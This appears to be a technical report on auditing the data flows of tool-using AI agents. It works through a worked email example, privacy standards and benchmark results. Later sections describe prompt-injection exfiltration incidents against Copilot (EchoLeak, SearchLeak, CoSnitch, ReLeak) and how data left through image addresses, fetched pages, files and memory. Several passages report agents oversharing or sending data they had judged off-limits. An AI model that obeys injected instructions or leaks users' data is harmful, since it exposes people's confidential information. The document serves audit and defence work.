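# Auditing the data flows of tool-using AI agents for unauthorised disclosure

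## How a tool-using agent handles data, and what an audit must show

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on their results. A tool is ordinary software that reads or changes something outside the model, for example by searching a mailbox, opening a file, loading a web page or sending a message. People use agents as assistants for email, documents and calendars. This work requires access to the accounts that hold the user's information, and the same access allows the agent to send that information to the wrong person. Unauthorised disclosure occurs when information reaches a recipient whom neither the task nor the data's owner permitted to have it.

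Auditing an agent's data flows means establishing from evidence whether it sent information only where its task permitted. For a conventional program, an analyst can read the code and work out which data can reach which output. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that an agent has no fixed program to read, because it in effect writes a new one for each request. The auditor therefore has to examine what the agent did with the data in a particular run, or examine controls that hold whatever the agent does.

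### The agent loop

Suppose that Dana asks her assistant, an agent with access to her mail, to summarise this week's mail about the Harbour contract and send the summary to Marco. Three messages match:

- E1 is a schedule. Dana and Marco may read it.
- E2 comes from Priya and is for Dana and Priya only. It gives the reserve price, the lowest sum the seller will accept, as 480,000.
- E3 comes from an outsider. It hides an instruction to send the summary to an outside address.

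Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the loop on which such an agent runs. For Dana's request it goes like this:

1. The application, meaning the ordinary software around the model, puts together the developer's instructions, Dana's request and a description of each tool.
2. The model processes this text and generates either a reply or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Here it requests a mailbox search for "Harbour".
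3. The application recognises the tool call and decides whether to run it. It runs the search.
4. The application adds the result, the full text of E1, E2 and E3, to the conversation.
5. The model receives the whole conversation again, now longer, and generates its next step: a request to send an email, with an address and a body.
6. The application sends the email and adds a confirmation. The model generates a reply to Dana instead of another tool call, and the loop ends.

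The context is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next step. Each message in it has a role (developer, user, model or tool), but the application joins the messages into a single string before it queries the model. After the search, the context of Dana's assistant therefore contains a schedule that Marco may read, a price that he may not, and an instruction from a stranger.

The model only generates requests to read or send data, and the application carries out or refuses each one. This helps an auditor because every read and transmission passes through software that can record or block it. It helps less when a tool runs arbitrary commands, because a single call can then include many reads and transmissions.

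A source is a point where data enters the agent, and a sink is a point where data can leave it or have an effect. In Dana's case, the mailbox search is a source and the send function is a sink. A request to load a web page is a less obvious sink. It transmits the page's address, and whoever runs the server can read any text the agent put in that address. A web tool is therefore both a source and a sink. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses "source" more narrowly, for a way in which an attacker can influence the system. Under that definition, E3 arrives through a source but E2 does not. An auditor tracing where the reserve price went needs the wider sense, which covers both.

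### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The hidden instruction in E3 is a prompt injection, which is text in the data an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. He distinguishes prompt injection, where the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, where someone directly tricks a model into producing embarrassing or forbidden output.

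Prompt injection works because an agent's instructions and data share one context. A conventional program takes its commands and its data through separate inputs. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the lack of this separation of privilege in an agent. Markers in the text show where a tool result begins, but the model processes everything as one sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text. An injection also does not have to look like a command. OpenAI reproduces one from 2025 that reads as a routine follow-up about restructuring materials and mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. It worked in half of the tests. OpenAI adds that filters usually miss such messages because detecting them is as hard as detecting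 a lie, often without the necessary background information.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" tests whether an injection can lead to data theft. An agent is exposed if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Dana's assistant gets all three from her mail account: E2 is private, anyone can send her an E3, and the assistant can write to any address. If she removes any one of them, this kind of attack fails. Outside communication is usually the easiest to remove. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, his running notes on the subject, welcomes OpenAI's Lockdown Mode of June 2026 for this reason, since it limits outgoing network requests without removing injected text.

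How often injections succeed now depends heavily on the model. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers mostly smaller or older models, a model acting as judge marked 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised on average, ranging from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9% for a light version of Gemini 3.1. A test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026 recorded no successes in 720 attempts against three newer Claude models. These ran in the "auto mode" of its coding agent, which screens actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any such screening could catch a malicious software package that a project's own instructions tell the agent to run. Even if the attempts are treated as independent, zero successes in 720 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, so an attacker who sends many emails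 could still succeed. OpenAI wrote in December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". For an audit, a good test record makes a leak less likely but cannot establish whether one happened on a particular day.

### Permission to read and permission to send

Ordinary access control governs who may open which file and use which tool, but it does not prevent the reserve price from reaching Marco. Dana may read all three emails, and the assistant reads them on her behalf. The assistant may send mail because the task requires it, and Dana chose Marco as the recipient.

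Security engineers have long distinguished access control, which governs who may access information, from information flow control, which governs where it may travel. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of safeguards, treats the two separately. In the catalogue, the usual "discretionary" form of access control leaves anyone who has access to information free to pass it on.

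Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to agents in *The Claws in Plain Sight*. They observe that tool permissions determine whether an agent may call a tool, but not which values the call may contain. They write the missing rule as a function, allow(*s*, *d*, *p*, *r*, *f*), where *s* is the source of the data, *d* the piece of data, *p* the purpose, *r* the destination and *f* the field of the tool call that would carry the data. For Dana, *s* is E2, *d* is the figure 480,000, *p* is the summary, *r* is Marco and *f* is the body of the email. The rule does not allow this disclosure, though it may well allow the same one to Priya.

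Nobody can know the right permissions for an agent before the user has stated the task. Keeping E2 away from the assistant would be the safest course for Dana's current task, but tomorrow she may ask it to answer Priya, and then it will need E2. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point with a browser agent that a user first asks to comment on an issue in a software project and then to summarise it. Commenting requires permission to write in one comment box, which summarising does not.

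### Four ways the run can end

Dana's request can go wrong in at least four ways, and they differ in how much trace they leave.

- The quoted price: the summary sent to Marco contains the figure 480,000.
- The paraphrased price: the summary tells Marco that the reserve is "just under half a million". The digits are gone and most of the information remains.
- The diverted summary: the assistant obeys E3 and sends the summary to the outside address. This is exfiltration, disclosure brought about by an attacker. It is unauthorised even if the summary leaves out the price, because the schedule in E1 was for Dana and Marco only.
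- The telling meeting: the price appears nowhere, in any wording, but it decides whether the assistant proposes a meeting to Marco. At 480,000 it proposes one; at 600,000 it would have sent the summary alone. If Marco knows or guesses what the proposal depended on, he has learned something about the price.

A search for the figure finds the quoted price but misses the paraphrase. The address is enough to identify the diverted summary, whatever its text. When the meeting itself reveals the information, the email to Marco contains nothing objectionable, and the leak lies in the difference between this run and a hypothetical one. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these forms as disclosure: verbatim text, paraphrase, and actions that reveal a fact without stating it.

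### Attack, misjudgement and misconfiguration

Only the diverted summary needs an attacker. The assistant could quote the price to Marco even if E3 were deleted from the mailbox, because the price looks like something a good summary should mention. The trifecta does not cover this case, which requires no untrusted content.

Misjudgement of this kind is common under test. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents, each pairing a model with an agent framework, on 936 office tasks. Every task could be completed without the protected details. A detail counted as protected only if a model judged that sharing it would be wrong under each of three personas, ranging from strict to relaxed about privacy. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. In one run, an HR employee asked for an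 update on a candidate, and GPT-6 Astra passed a background-check record to the hiring manager, much as Dana's assistant might pass on the price.

Those rates overstate what an ordinary user would see, because the researchers had a model reword the tasks in ways known to invite oversharing, such as by asking for a self-contained briefing. The differences between types of data are probably more informative than the overall rates. Agents leaked credit card information in 17.1% of cases and personal preferences in 84.7%. They are better at protecting information that looks secret in any context than information that should be kept only from certain people. A reserve price in a business email seems closer to the second kind.

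Misconfiguration is the remaining cause. Suppose Dana's mail tool copies every outgoing message to a project mailing list because of a setting someone chose last year. Even if the model makes no mistake, its summary still goes to people who should not have it.

These causes can also combine. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a coding agent whose makers had mistakenly let one network command run without approval, and an injection that used the command to send secrets out. Dong and colleagues tested a case that could be either attack or misjudgement. They gave five models a customer's age, gender, income and occupation, a task that needed none of these details, and in most sessions an increasingly urgent memo claiming that the details were mandatory. Such a memo could as easily come from a careless colleague as from an attacker. At least one value leaked in half of the 120 sessions, and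 in 8 of the 30 sessions under the strictest policy, which listed the four details as prohibited and stated that it took precedence over any such memo. The samples are small and the models are no longer the newest.

An auditor has reason to distinguish the causes, because each leaves its evidence in a different place. An injection remains in the context, where the auditor can find and read E3. A misjudgement leaves no injected text there. A bad setting may appear only in the tool's configuration and not in the conversation.

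### What the auditor may have to do

An auditor may have to prevent a forbidden flow, detect it as it happens, or establish afterwards whether it occurred. NIST's catalogue has a safeguard for each. The first, the basic flow-control requirement, is to enforce rules on where information may go. The second is to examine information during transfer for content that must not leave. The third is to identify the source and destination of each transfer, which NIST notes allows investigators to reconstruct events.

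Prevention has to happen between the model's request and the application's action, at step 3 of the loop and again before the email goes out. The familiar method, asking the user to approve each action, is weak. Willison cites a study from Anthropic of 1,053 paid developers in which a clearly dangerous command was swapped into one approval prompt per session. Only 13.6% of participants refused it. Detection can happen a moment later but needs to recognise the price in any form. A later investigation has more time but depends entirely on what the system recorded.

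That last task depends on which event the record proves. Dong and colleagues separate a violation by the agent, where the model generates a call containing data it may not send, from an executed disclosure, where the application also releases the call. Their own 60 leaking sessions were violations by the agent, because the researchers captured every call locally and sent nothing. If Dana's log holds only the model's requests, it can show only that the assistant tried to send Marco the price. The auditor needs the application's record to show that the message was sent, and the mail server's record to show that Marco received it.

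The assistant's closing reply to Dana is poor evidence of any of this, because "I have sent Marco the summary" is true whether or not the summary contained the price. In the same experiment, two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions. The researchers used word-based markers to look for talk of prohibitions and exceptions in the surrounding text, and found none in those sessions. An auditor who also has the prompt, the rules on who may receive what, and the exact values in each tool call can see a copied value directly.

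The record should also include the results that tools return. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark that examines what agents acquire as well as what they disclose, logs the name, arguments and return value of every call. Without the return values, an auditor who finds 480,000 in the email to Marco cannot tell whether the figure came from Priya's message or from another document. If Dana typed the figure into her request and asked the assistant to pass it on, the question is instead whether she was entitled to share it.

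## What makes a disclosure authorised

Suppose the auditor has a complete record of Dana's run: every email the assistant read, every value it sent, and proof that Marco received the message. The record shows that the assistant sent Marco the reserve price from Priya's email. To decide whether that was wrong, the auditor also needs a standard precise enough that two people applying it to the same record reach the same verdict.

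### Reading, passing on and carrying out a task

Permission to read an item does not include permission to share it, and permission to share may be limited to certain people or subject to certain terms. A task grants an even narrower permission. When Dana asks her assistant for a summary for Marco, she allows it to send him what that summary requires, on this occasion. Nobody has told Dana that she may share E2 with Marco, and her request for a summary does not clearly cover sharing it either.

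Checking a rule about passing data on takes more evidence than checking a rule about reading it. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) gives a database example in which the public may see a statistic about a group of people only if it draws on at least three of them. To apply this rule, the database must identify which rows went into each statistic as well as who ran the query.

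If Dana explicitly tells the assistant to send Marco the price, any fault is hers, not the assistant's. Most requests are less explicit, and the standards in use differ on which disclosures such requests authorise.

### Allowed readers

The simplest standard gives each item a list of the people who may know it. Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, write this as an allow-set *A*(*f*) ⊆ *P*, where *f* is a sensitive fact and *P* is everyone involved in the situation. A violation occurs when *f* reaches someone outside *A*(*f*). For Dana's mail:

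- *A*(reserve price) = {Dana, Priya}
- *A*(schedule) = {Dana, Marco}

Marco is not in the set of recipients authorised to receive the price, so the assistant may not quote it to him. Nor may the assistant paraphrase it as "just under half a million", provided the auditor recognises that phrase as the same fact. The outsider's address is in neither set of authorised recipients, so the assistant may not send either piece of information there.

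An auditor can apply this rule knowing only what the assistant sent and to whom, and software can work out a reader set for combined items from the sets of the individual items, which is the basis of taint tracking. But the rule doesn't account for purpose or quantity, so it would let the assistant send Marco the whole schedule when he needed one date. It also depends on how finely the data is divided. If E2 also mentions the address of a public building, a reader set attached to the whole message keeps the address from Marco too.

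### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity in 2004 as an account of what privacy is. On this view, as *Say Something Else* (2026) summarises it, privacy is neither secrecy nor control over one's data. It consists in information flowing in ways that suit the social setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow:

- the sender
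- the recipient
- the data subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as "in confidence" or "with the patient's consent"

A flow is appropriate only if its sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle all conform to the norms of the setting, so a change in one can reverse the verdict. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that emails John's manager and mentions that John is talking to other companies about a job. The disclosure is wrong if the assistant found this in John's private calendar, but acceptable if it came from the transcript of a meeting that the manager attended.

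In Dana's case, the sender is Dana, acting through her assistant, the recipient is Marco, the subject is the seller, the type is a reserve price, and the terms are confidence between Dana and Priya. The recipient and the terms both conflict with those on which Priya shared the figure. Checking the reader set would also show that the disclosure is unauthorised, but not why, and knowing why helps with cases nobody listed. If the seller's lawyer asked for the price, the norms of a sale would probably allow the disclosure, but a reader-set check would block it until someone added the lawyer.

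The theory gives the form of a norm, but others must supply its content. Adam Barth and colleagues, who expressed contextual integrity in formal logic in 2006, derived their norms from legislation. Later researchers have asked people what they find appropriate, and people often disagree. Medicine has settled norms about who may learn a diagnosis, but there are fewer settled norms for correspondence about a contract. Two careful auditors could therefore agree on all five parameters of Dana's email and still disagree about the verdict.

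### Data minimisation

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) defines data minimisation for agents as using potentially sensitive information only if it is necessary to complete the task. For example, an agent may use a social security number to file a tax return but not to buy groceries.

This test seems to exclude the price when applied to Dana's request, since Marco can follow the week's events without it. But she asked for a summary of the Harbour mail, and the price may be the most important thing in E2. Necessity is easy to judge when the agent has to fill in a form with fixed fields, but much harder when it has to write free text.

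Minimisation also does not depend on whether the recipient is entitled to the information. If Marco's work did require the price, the principle would allow the assistant to send it to him, whatever Priya had said. In other respects it is stricter than the reader set, because it rules out sending parts of the schedule that Marco may read but does not need. A sensible audit would therefore use the reader set as the outer limit and, within it, judge what the assistant sent by whether the recipient needed it.

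Telling an agent to use only what it needs does not remove its access to the rest. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that web agents missing a piece of information looked for it in sources they had no authority to use, because those sources were still accessible.

### Approval, prior knowledge and inference

Dana may read the sent summary and say that she would have told Marco the price anyway. Her approval suggests that the disclosure did little harm, but the assistant did not have that approval when it sent the email, and Dana cannot waive Priya's interest. The auditor should record the violation and the later approval as separate facts. If Dana and Priya want Marco to have such figures in future, they can add him to the set of authorised recipients.

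Marco may already know the price. The planner that Staab and colleagues built profiles what each recipient knows, so it does not treat information they already have as a leak. This is harder for an auditor, because the agent's record does not show whether Marco knew the price unless an earlier message to him contains it. Repeating the price to him could still disclose something, because Shim and colleagues count confirming or denying a sensitive fact as disclosure. If Marco had heard 480,000 only as a rumour, he would now have written confirmation from Dana.

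Two harmless facts can also reveal the reserve price when combined. Suppose one email gives the deposit as 48,000 and another says that deposits are a tenth of the reserve. If Marco may read both, a check of each item against its reader set will pass them, and he can calculate the reserve. To catch such inferences, Staab and colleagues use a model that combines what the agent plans to send with what the recipient probably knows, and treats any new sensitive conclusion as another item to check before anything is sent. In one of their pilot cases, an agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" and deviations from a procedure revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review. The method depends on a good guess about what the recipient knows or can look up. For example, the phrase "medical hardship" sounds vague, but it reveals more to a hospital creditor that can look up the clinical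 records.

### Who writes the policy

Dana could decide each case herself. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that intercepts each tool call and identifies which private items the call would reveal and to whom. If the user has not yet ruled on sharing an item with that recipient, GAAP prompts them for a decision and stores it for later calls. The check does not rely on the model's judgement. GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in the researchers' tests and reduced task success by up to 10%.

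This arrangement is weak because it relies on a person's answers. People who face many requests start approving them without much thought, as happened with the paid developers who let a dangerous command through. A stored answer can also remain in force after the reason for it has passed. If Dana releases the price to Marco for one negotiation, the permission also covers his next request, until she changes it. She also may not see what she is approving. An airline's check-in confirmation can contain a passport number, so GAAP logs what it has disclosed to each service and treats anything the service returns as possibly containing that data.

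An employer's administrators can write rules once for every agent on its systems, as Summers and colleagues propose. This works for general rules such as the three-person minimum, but not for restrictions on a single message, because an administrator doesn't know that this week's email from Priya is meant only for Dana.

Priya does know, and could mark the email when she sends it. But information often has more than one owner. The reserve price concerns the seller as well as Priya, and *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests models on information in which several people have a stake. Someone can also forge consent. Shim and colleagues describe a scenario in which a man's ex-wife writes from his account to say that he agrees to release his diagnosis to her.

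The remaining option is to have a model derive the policy from the request. Stanley and colleagues cite two such systems, Conseca, in which a model writes a policy to suit the context, and MiniScope, which computes the smallest set of account permissions a task requires. From Dana's request, a model could derive "search the mailbox, then send one email, to Marco". That policy stops the diverted summary but does not cover the price, because the request does not mention it. To learn that Marco should not have the price, the model would have to read E2, and if it reads the mailbox before writing the policy, the stranger's instructions in E3 can influence the policy.

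Derived policies also contain mistakes. Staab and colleagues examined 200 tasks in which their planner still disclosed information it shouldn't have. In 101, it had chosen more detail than the task needed, such as a full street address when the recipient only had to confirm a postcode. In 62, it had misjudged what was sensitive or what someone had authorised, for example by treating a customs broker's broad request for technical specifications as permission to send a secret formula. The planner can ask the user when it is unsure, but with GPT-5.4 it asked in 89.4% of tasks, which leaves most of the work to the user. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable after seeing other agents disclose theirs. A policy written by the model that also did the task is weak evidence for an audit, since the same misunderstanding can affect both.

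### Oversharing without an attacker

Researchers have built tests based on each of these standards, in which the agent has a task and more information than it should pass on, and nobody attacks it.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested minimisation with 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. Each task came with a chat or email thread that mixed useful details with private ones the task did not need. An agent was counted as leaking if a private detail appeared in any of its actions. Leak rates ranged from about 10% for an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46% for GPT-4o mini. The kind of task mattered at least as much as the model. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that called for a forum post, but in only 1 of the 26 that called for adding a product to a wish list. Dana's summary resembles the forum post, because no fixed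 fields limit what goes into it.

Models from 2026 still overshare. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list and other apps. Each scenario specified items the agent's output had to include and items it had to omit. Twelve agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8%, but its rate was lowered by refusals. It refused 41.9% of the scenarios and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

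The researchers warn against reading these rates as estimates of ordinary use, because they had searched for scenarios in which other models completed the task and overshared. Some of the labels are debatable. In one run, the user asked the agent to check a to-do list and send Nora, who wanted a status update, "a quick message with the remaining". Claude Opus 4.7 sent all twelve items, four of which, including the vet and the plumber, were scored as leaks. Some users would say the agent did what they had asked.

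Staab and colleagues used reader sets. Their benchmark has 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences, usually of about six tasks each. New mail, notes and calendar entries arrive as the agent works. The table compares ordinary agents with agents that first plan what each recipient may learn.

| Model | Tasks without a detected leak | Sequences without one | Sequences without one, after planning |
|---|---|---|---|
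| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% | 52.9% | 75.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% | 51.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 38.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 37.8% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.5% | 14.6% | 69.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 68.1% | 13.0% | 58.8% |

The sequence results are close to what independent leaks would produce. If an agent has an 83.4% chance of completing each task without leaking, its chance of completing six without leaking is 0.834⁶, or about 34%. A leak rate that seems tolerable for one request therefore makes a leak probable within a few requests. The user may well not notice, because 86% to 92% of the ordinary agents' leaks occurred in tasks that the agents completed successfully. Planning helps, but it lowered GPT-5.4's average task score from 0.92 to 0.77. These results warrant some caution because Gemini 3 Flash both generated the mailboxes and judged the leaks.

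Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 10.5% of these tasks but in 94.4% of the office tasks that Guo and colleagues had reworded to invite oversharing. The two sets of tasks were also run on different agent frameworks. A leak rate describes a model on a particular set of tasks, so an auditor cannot assume that it applies to Dana's mailbox.

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) studied how leaks build up over many tasks in *CIMemories*. They gave models about 147 remembered facts about an invented person and asked for messages to recipients such as a landlord or a loan officer. Their measure, violation@*n*, covers every fact that the model should withhold in at least one task, and counts a fact as leaked if the model reveals it in any such task in any of *n* attempts. If a fact has probability *p* of leaking in one attempt, it leaks at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,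 which is 23% for *p* = 5% and *n* = 5. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when each task was attempted five times. An auditor who reruns Dana's request once and sees no price has therefore learned little about what the assistant usually does.

These figures probably understate the leakage, because the judge counted a fact only when the message stated its entire value. An approximation such as "just under half a million" would not have counted. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 14.8%, but conveyed only 44% of the facts its messages needed. Training may improve the balance between withholding and conveying facts. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a method that kept a small model's violations below 5% after 48 tasks, against about 26% without it.

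The labels in this benchmark give some idea of how often the standard is uncertain. GPT-5, which was also one of the models tested, labelled each fact while playing three personas with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only unanimous labels. This left an average of about 56 of the 147 facts in each task unlabelled.

### Stating a norm and following it

A model can correctly identify a disclosure as wrong and still make it. Shao and colleagues showed this in 2024 with 493 cases drawn from US privacy rules, research papers and crowd workers, each defined by the five parameters of contextual integrity. They asked each model whether the disclosure was acceptable, then had it write the last step of a task that could prompt the same disclosure. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions correctly but leaked information in 26.4% of the tasks. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.8% correctly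 but leaked information in 38.3%.

The comparison overstates what the models know, because the correct answer to every question was "no", so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. The evidence from web tasks is also mixed. Zharmagambetov and colleagues report that models do far better when questioned than when acting, but the acting scores in that comparison match the task-success scores in their main results. If the privacy scores from those results are used instead, the gap remains large for GPT-4o mini (89% when questioned, 54% when acting), almost disappears for GPT-4 Turbo, and reverses for Llama 3.3 (82% when questioned, 88% when acting).

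The most likely explanation for the gap, where it exists, is that a model asked about a disclosure has already had it pointed out, whereas a model doing a task has to notice it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, repeated the 2024 test and read the reasoning that models wrote before they leaked. It rarely mentioned privacy and was almost entirely about finishing the task. The researchers then had models list every flow by its five parameters and judge each one before writing. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 33.1% to 8.3%. When it made the judgements without writing them out, the rate was 11.4%.

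The same group found substantially higher risks when it turned the static cases into PrivacyLens-Live, in which agents call working tools and exchange messages with other agents. In the original test, GPT-4 had produced the earlier steps and the model being tested wrote only the final one, so it could not make mistakes earlier.

The wording of an instruction affects how often agents leak information. Goel and Gurevych told three agents to name the recipient, and the norms that applied to that recipient, before writing. The leak rate in attempted scenarios fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents included the required items more often. Staab and colleagues found a much smaller effect from a general instruction to protect privacy, which changed the share of clean tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points and lowered it for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

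An agent may write down a correct judgement and still act against it. Wang and colleagues examined the 36 leaks that remained when DeepSeek-R1 used their method. In 18 the model had judged the flow acceptable, but in 11 it had correctly judged it unacceptable and sent the information anyway. Even if Dana's log contains the assistant's note that the price is for Priya only, the auditor still has to read the email to Marco to check whether it disclosed the price.

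## Exfiltration incidents and the channels they used

An auditor who reads only the email to Marco can miss a leak of the price, because the price usually has several other ways out. In the best-documented attacks on AI assistants from 2025 and 2026, the agent sent the attacker no message. In some cases, a browser loaded an image and the request carried the data out. In others, a background service processed a file, or a program reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment.

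### What counts as a channel

An exfiltration channel is a path by which an attacker can obtain data that an agent has read. It requires something to carry the data, such as the body of an email or the address of a web page, and something to send it to a place where the attacker can read it. Software that the agent does not control may do the sending.

Suppose that E3 had asked for the reserve price instead of the summary. The price could then leave in any of these ways:

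| Channel | What the assistant does | What transmits the price |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Emails the price to the outside address | The mail tool |
| Fetched page | Opens a web page whose address contains the price | The web tool |
| Image | Includes in its reply to Dana an image whose address contains the price | Dana's browser, as it displays the reply |
| Link | Includes a link whose address contains the price | Dana's browser, if she clicks |
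| File | Saves the price in a folder outsiders can open, or in a document that loads something from outside | The storage service |
| Code | Runs a program that contacts an outside server | The sandbox, if its isolation fails |

A sandbox isolates a program from the rest of the system and often from the internet. The timing and order of an agent's actions can also convey information, but auditing these covert channels requires different methods.

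The application can refuse or record tool calls, such as sending a message or fetching a page. Displaying an image requires no tool call, so the agent's log shows only the assistant's reply to Dana.

### Images in the answer

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Itay Ravia, who leads the research team, describes the attack in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The model followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the address of an image. The browser requested the image automatically,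 and the information went with the request.

Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim only has to use the assistant, without opening the email, following a link or approving anything. The attacker doesn't need to know what the victim will ask, since Ravia's team could make a single email turn up in response to questions on many topics.

Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He regards this as the clearest warning sign in the attack, and argues that an outside email should not be able to make the model use internal data. The principle fits EchoLeak well, but it is too broad to enforce as it stands. If a customer emails Dana to ask for the latest schedule, an assistant that drafts a useful reply must also use internal information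 to answer an outsider's request. Whether that disclosure is authorised depends on whether Dana wanted the reply and who receives it.

The agent's log would have shown EchoLeak's searches, which looked like any others, but not the transmission. The full text of Copilot's answer would have been more useful, because it contained the image's address, which included the stolen text. The sources Copilot cited to the employee would not have helped, since the attack could keep the malicious email out of them. An auditor could have found that email only in the application's own record of what it retrieved.

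SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, also used an image but started from a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a search request for Copilot (Varonis, *SearchLeak*, 2026). After one click, Copilot treated the request as an instruction, searched the victim's mailbox and generated an answer with an image. The image's address included an email's title, which could contain a security code. The browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing.

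Copilot displayed the image's address as plain text in the finished answer, so an auditor who saw only that answer could conclude that the image had never loaded. The browser's network record would show that it had. A browser history that keeps full addresses would also be evidence, because the link contained the attacker's instruction word for word. Varonis advises security teams to look for such instructions in links to Copilot.

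Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called SearchLeak critical, while Microsoft scored its severity 6.5 out of 10 (medium) and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Microsoft counted the victim's click as a mitigating factor, while the database rated the attack as needing no user interaction.

The judgement about whether the victim has to act can account for the whole difference between the scores. CVSS 3.1, a widely used scoring formula, gives 7.5 to a remote attack that is easy to carry out, needs neither an account nor any action by the victim, and exposes confidential data without altering it. The score falls to 6.5 if the victim has to act. Varonis describes a click, so Microsoft's assessment fits the attack better. The word "critical" may also be Microsoft's, since Varonis attributes it to the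 company, whose security notices give a severity label alongside the score. Neither rating measures the damage to a particular organisation, which depends on what the victim's account can access.

### Trusted services as relays

Microsoft's page allowed the browser to load images only from certain sites. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser contacted a permitted Microsoft service, which then contacted the attacker's server. In SearchLeak, that service was Bing.

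A list of permitted sites therefore controls only where data goes first. If Dana's browser log keeps site names but not full addresses, it shows only an ordinary visit to Bing. The full address would show the price and its final destination, though the auditor might have to decode the price before a search for 480,000 could find it. The relay's log would show the second request, but Microsoft holds that log, not Dana's employer.

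Blocking one such route does not necessarily block similar ones. On 3 December, Simonovich (2026) disclosed in *ReLeak* three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the team behind EchoLeak had found. One again used an image and Bing. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that it resembles SearchLeak, except that SearchLeak required a click. Microsoft had already patched SearchLeak when Varonis published it in June. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft did not fix the image flaw until 15 November.

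### Pages the assistant fetches

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) describes an attack that used Copilot's own web tool to send out data. It affected Copilot Personal, which users can connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. The attacker's link opened Copilot and ran the attacker's instruction immediately. Copilot read the victim's connected accounts, put what it found into a web address and opened that address as though to summarise the page. The run continued even if the victim closed the tab.

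Varonis says that this request is indistinguishable, at the network level, from Copilot's other page requests. Its form is the same, but its content and purpose differ. A log of every fetch with its full address would show an auditor that the assistant visited an unfamiliar site immediately after reading the mailbox, and that the address contained text from an email. If Dana had asked only for a summary of her mail, nothing in her request would explain the visit. A complete log of tool calls would expose CoSnitch more directly than it would any of the other attacks.

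A second part of CoSnitch would be harder to trace. A malicious web page could make Copilot save the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory, where they would affect later conversations. According to Varonis, this left no log entry that security software would flag, and the only record was in Copilot's memory settings. An auditor examining one of those later conversations would not find the web page that planted the instructions.

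### Files and messages that release data later

Another ReLeak attack used documents that Copilot created. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that Copilot could save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with a link that contained confidential data. When Microsoft's servers later processed the file in the background, they sent the data out. Antipov reports that in the researchers' tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not the employee opened the document.

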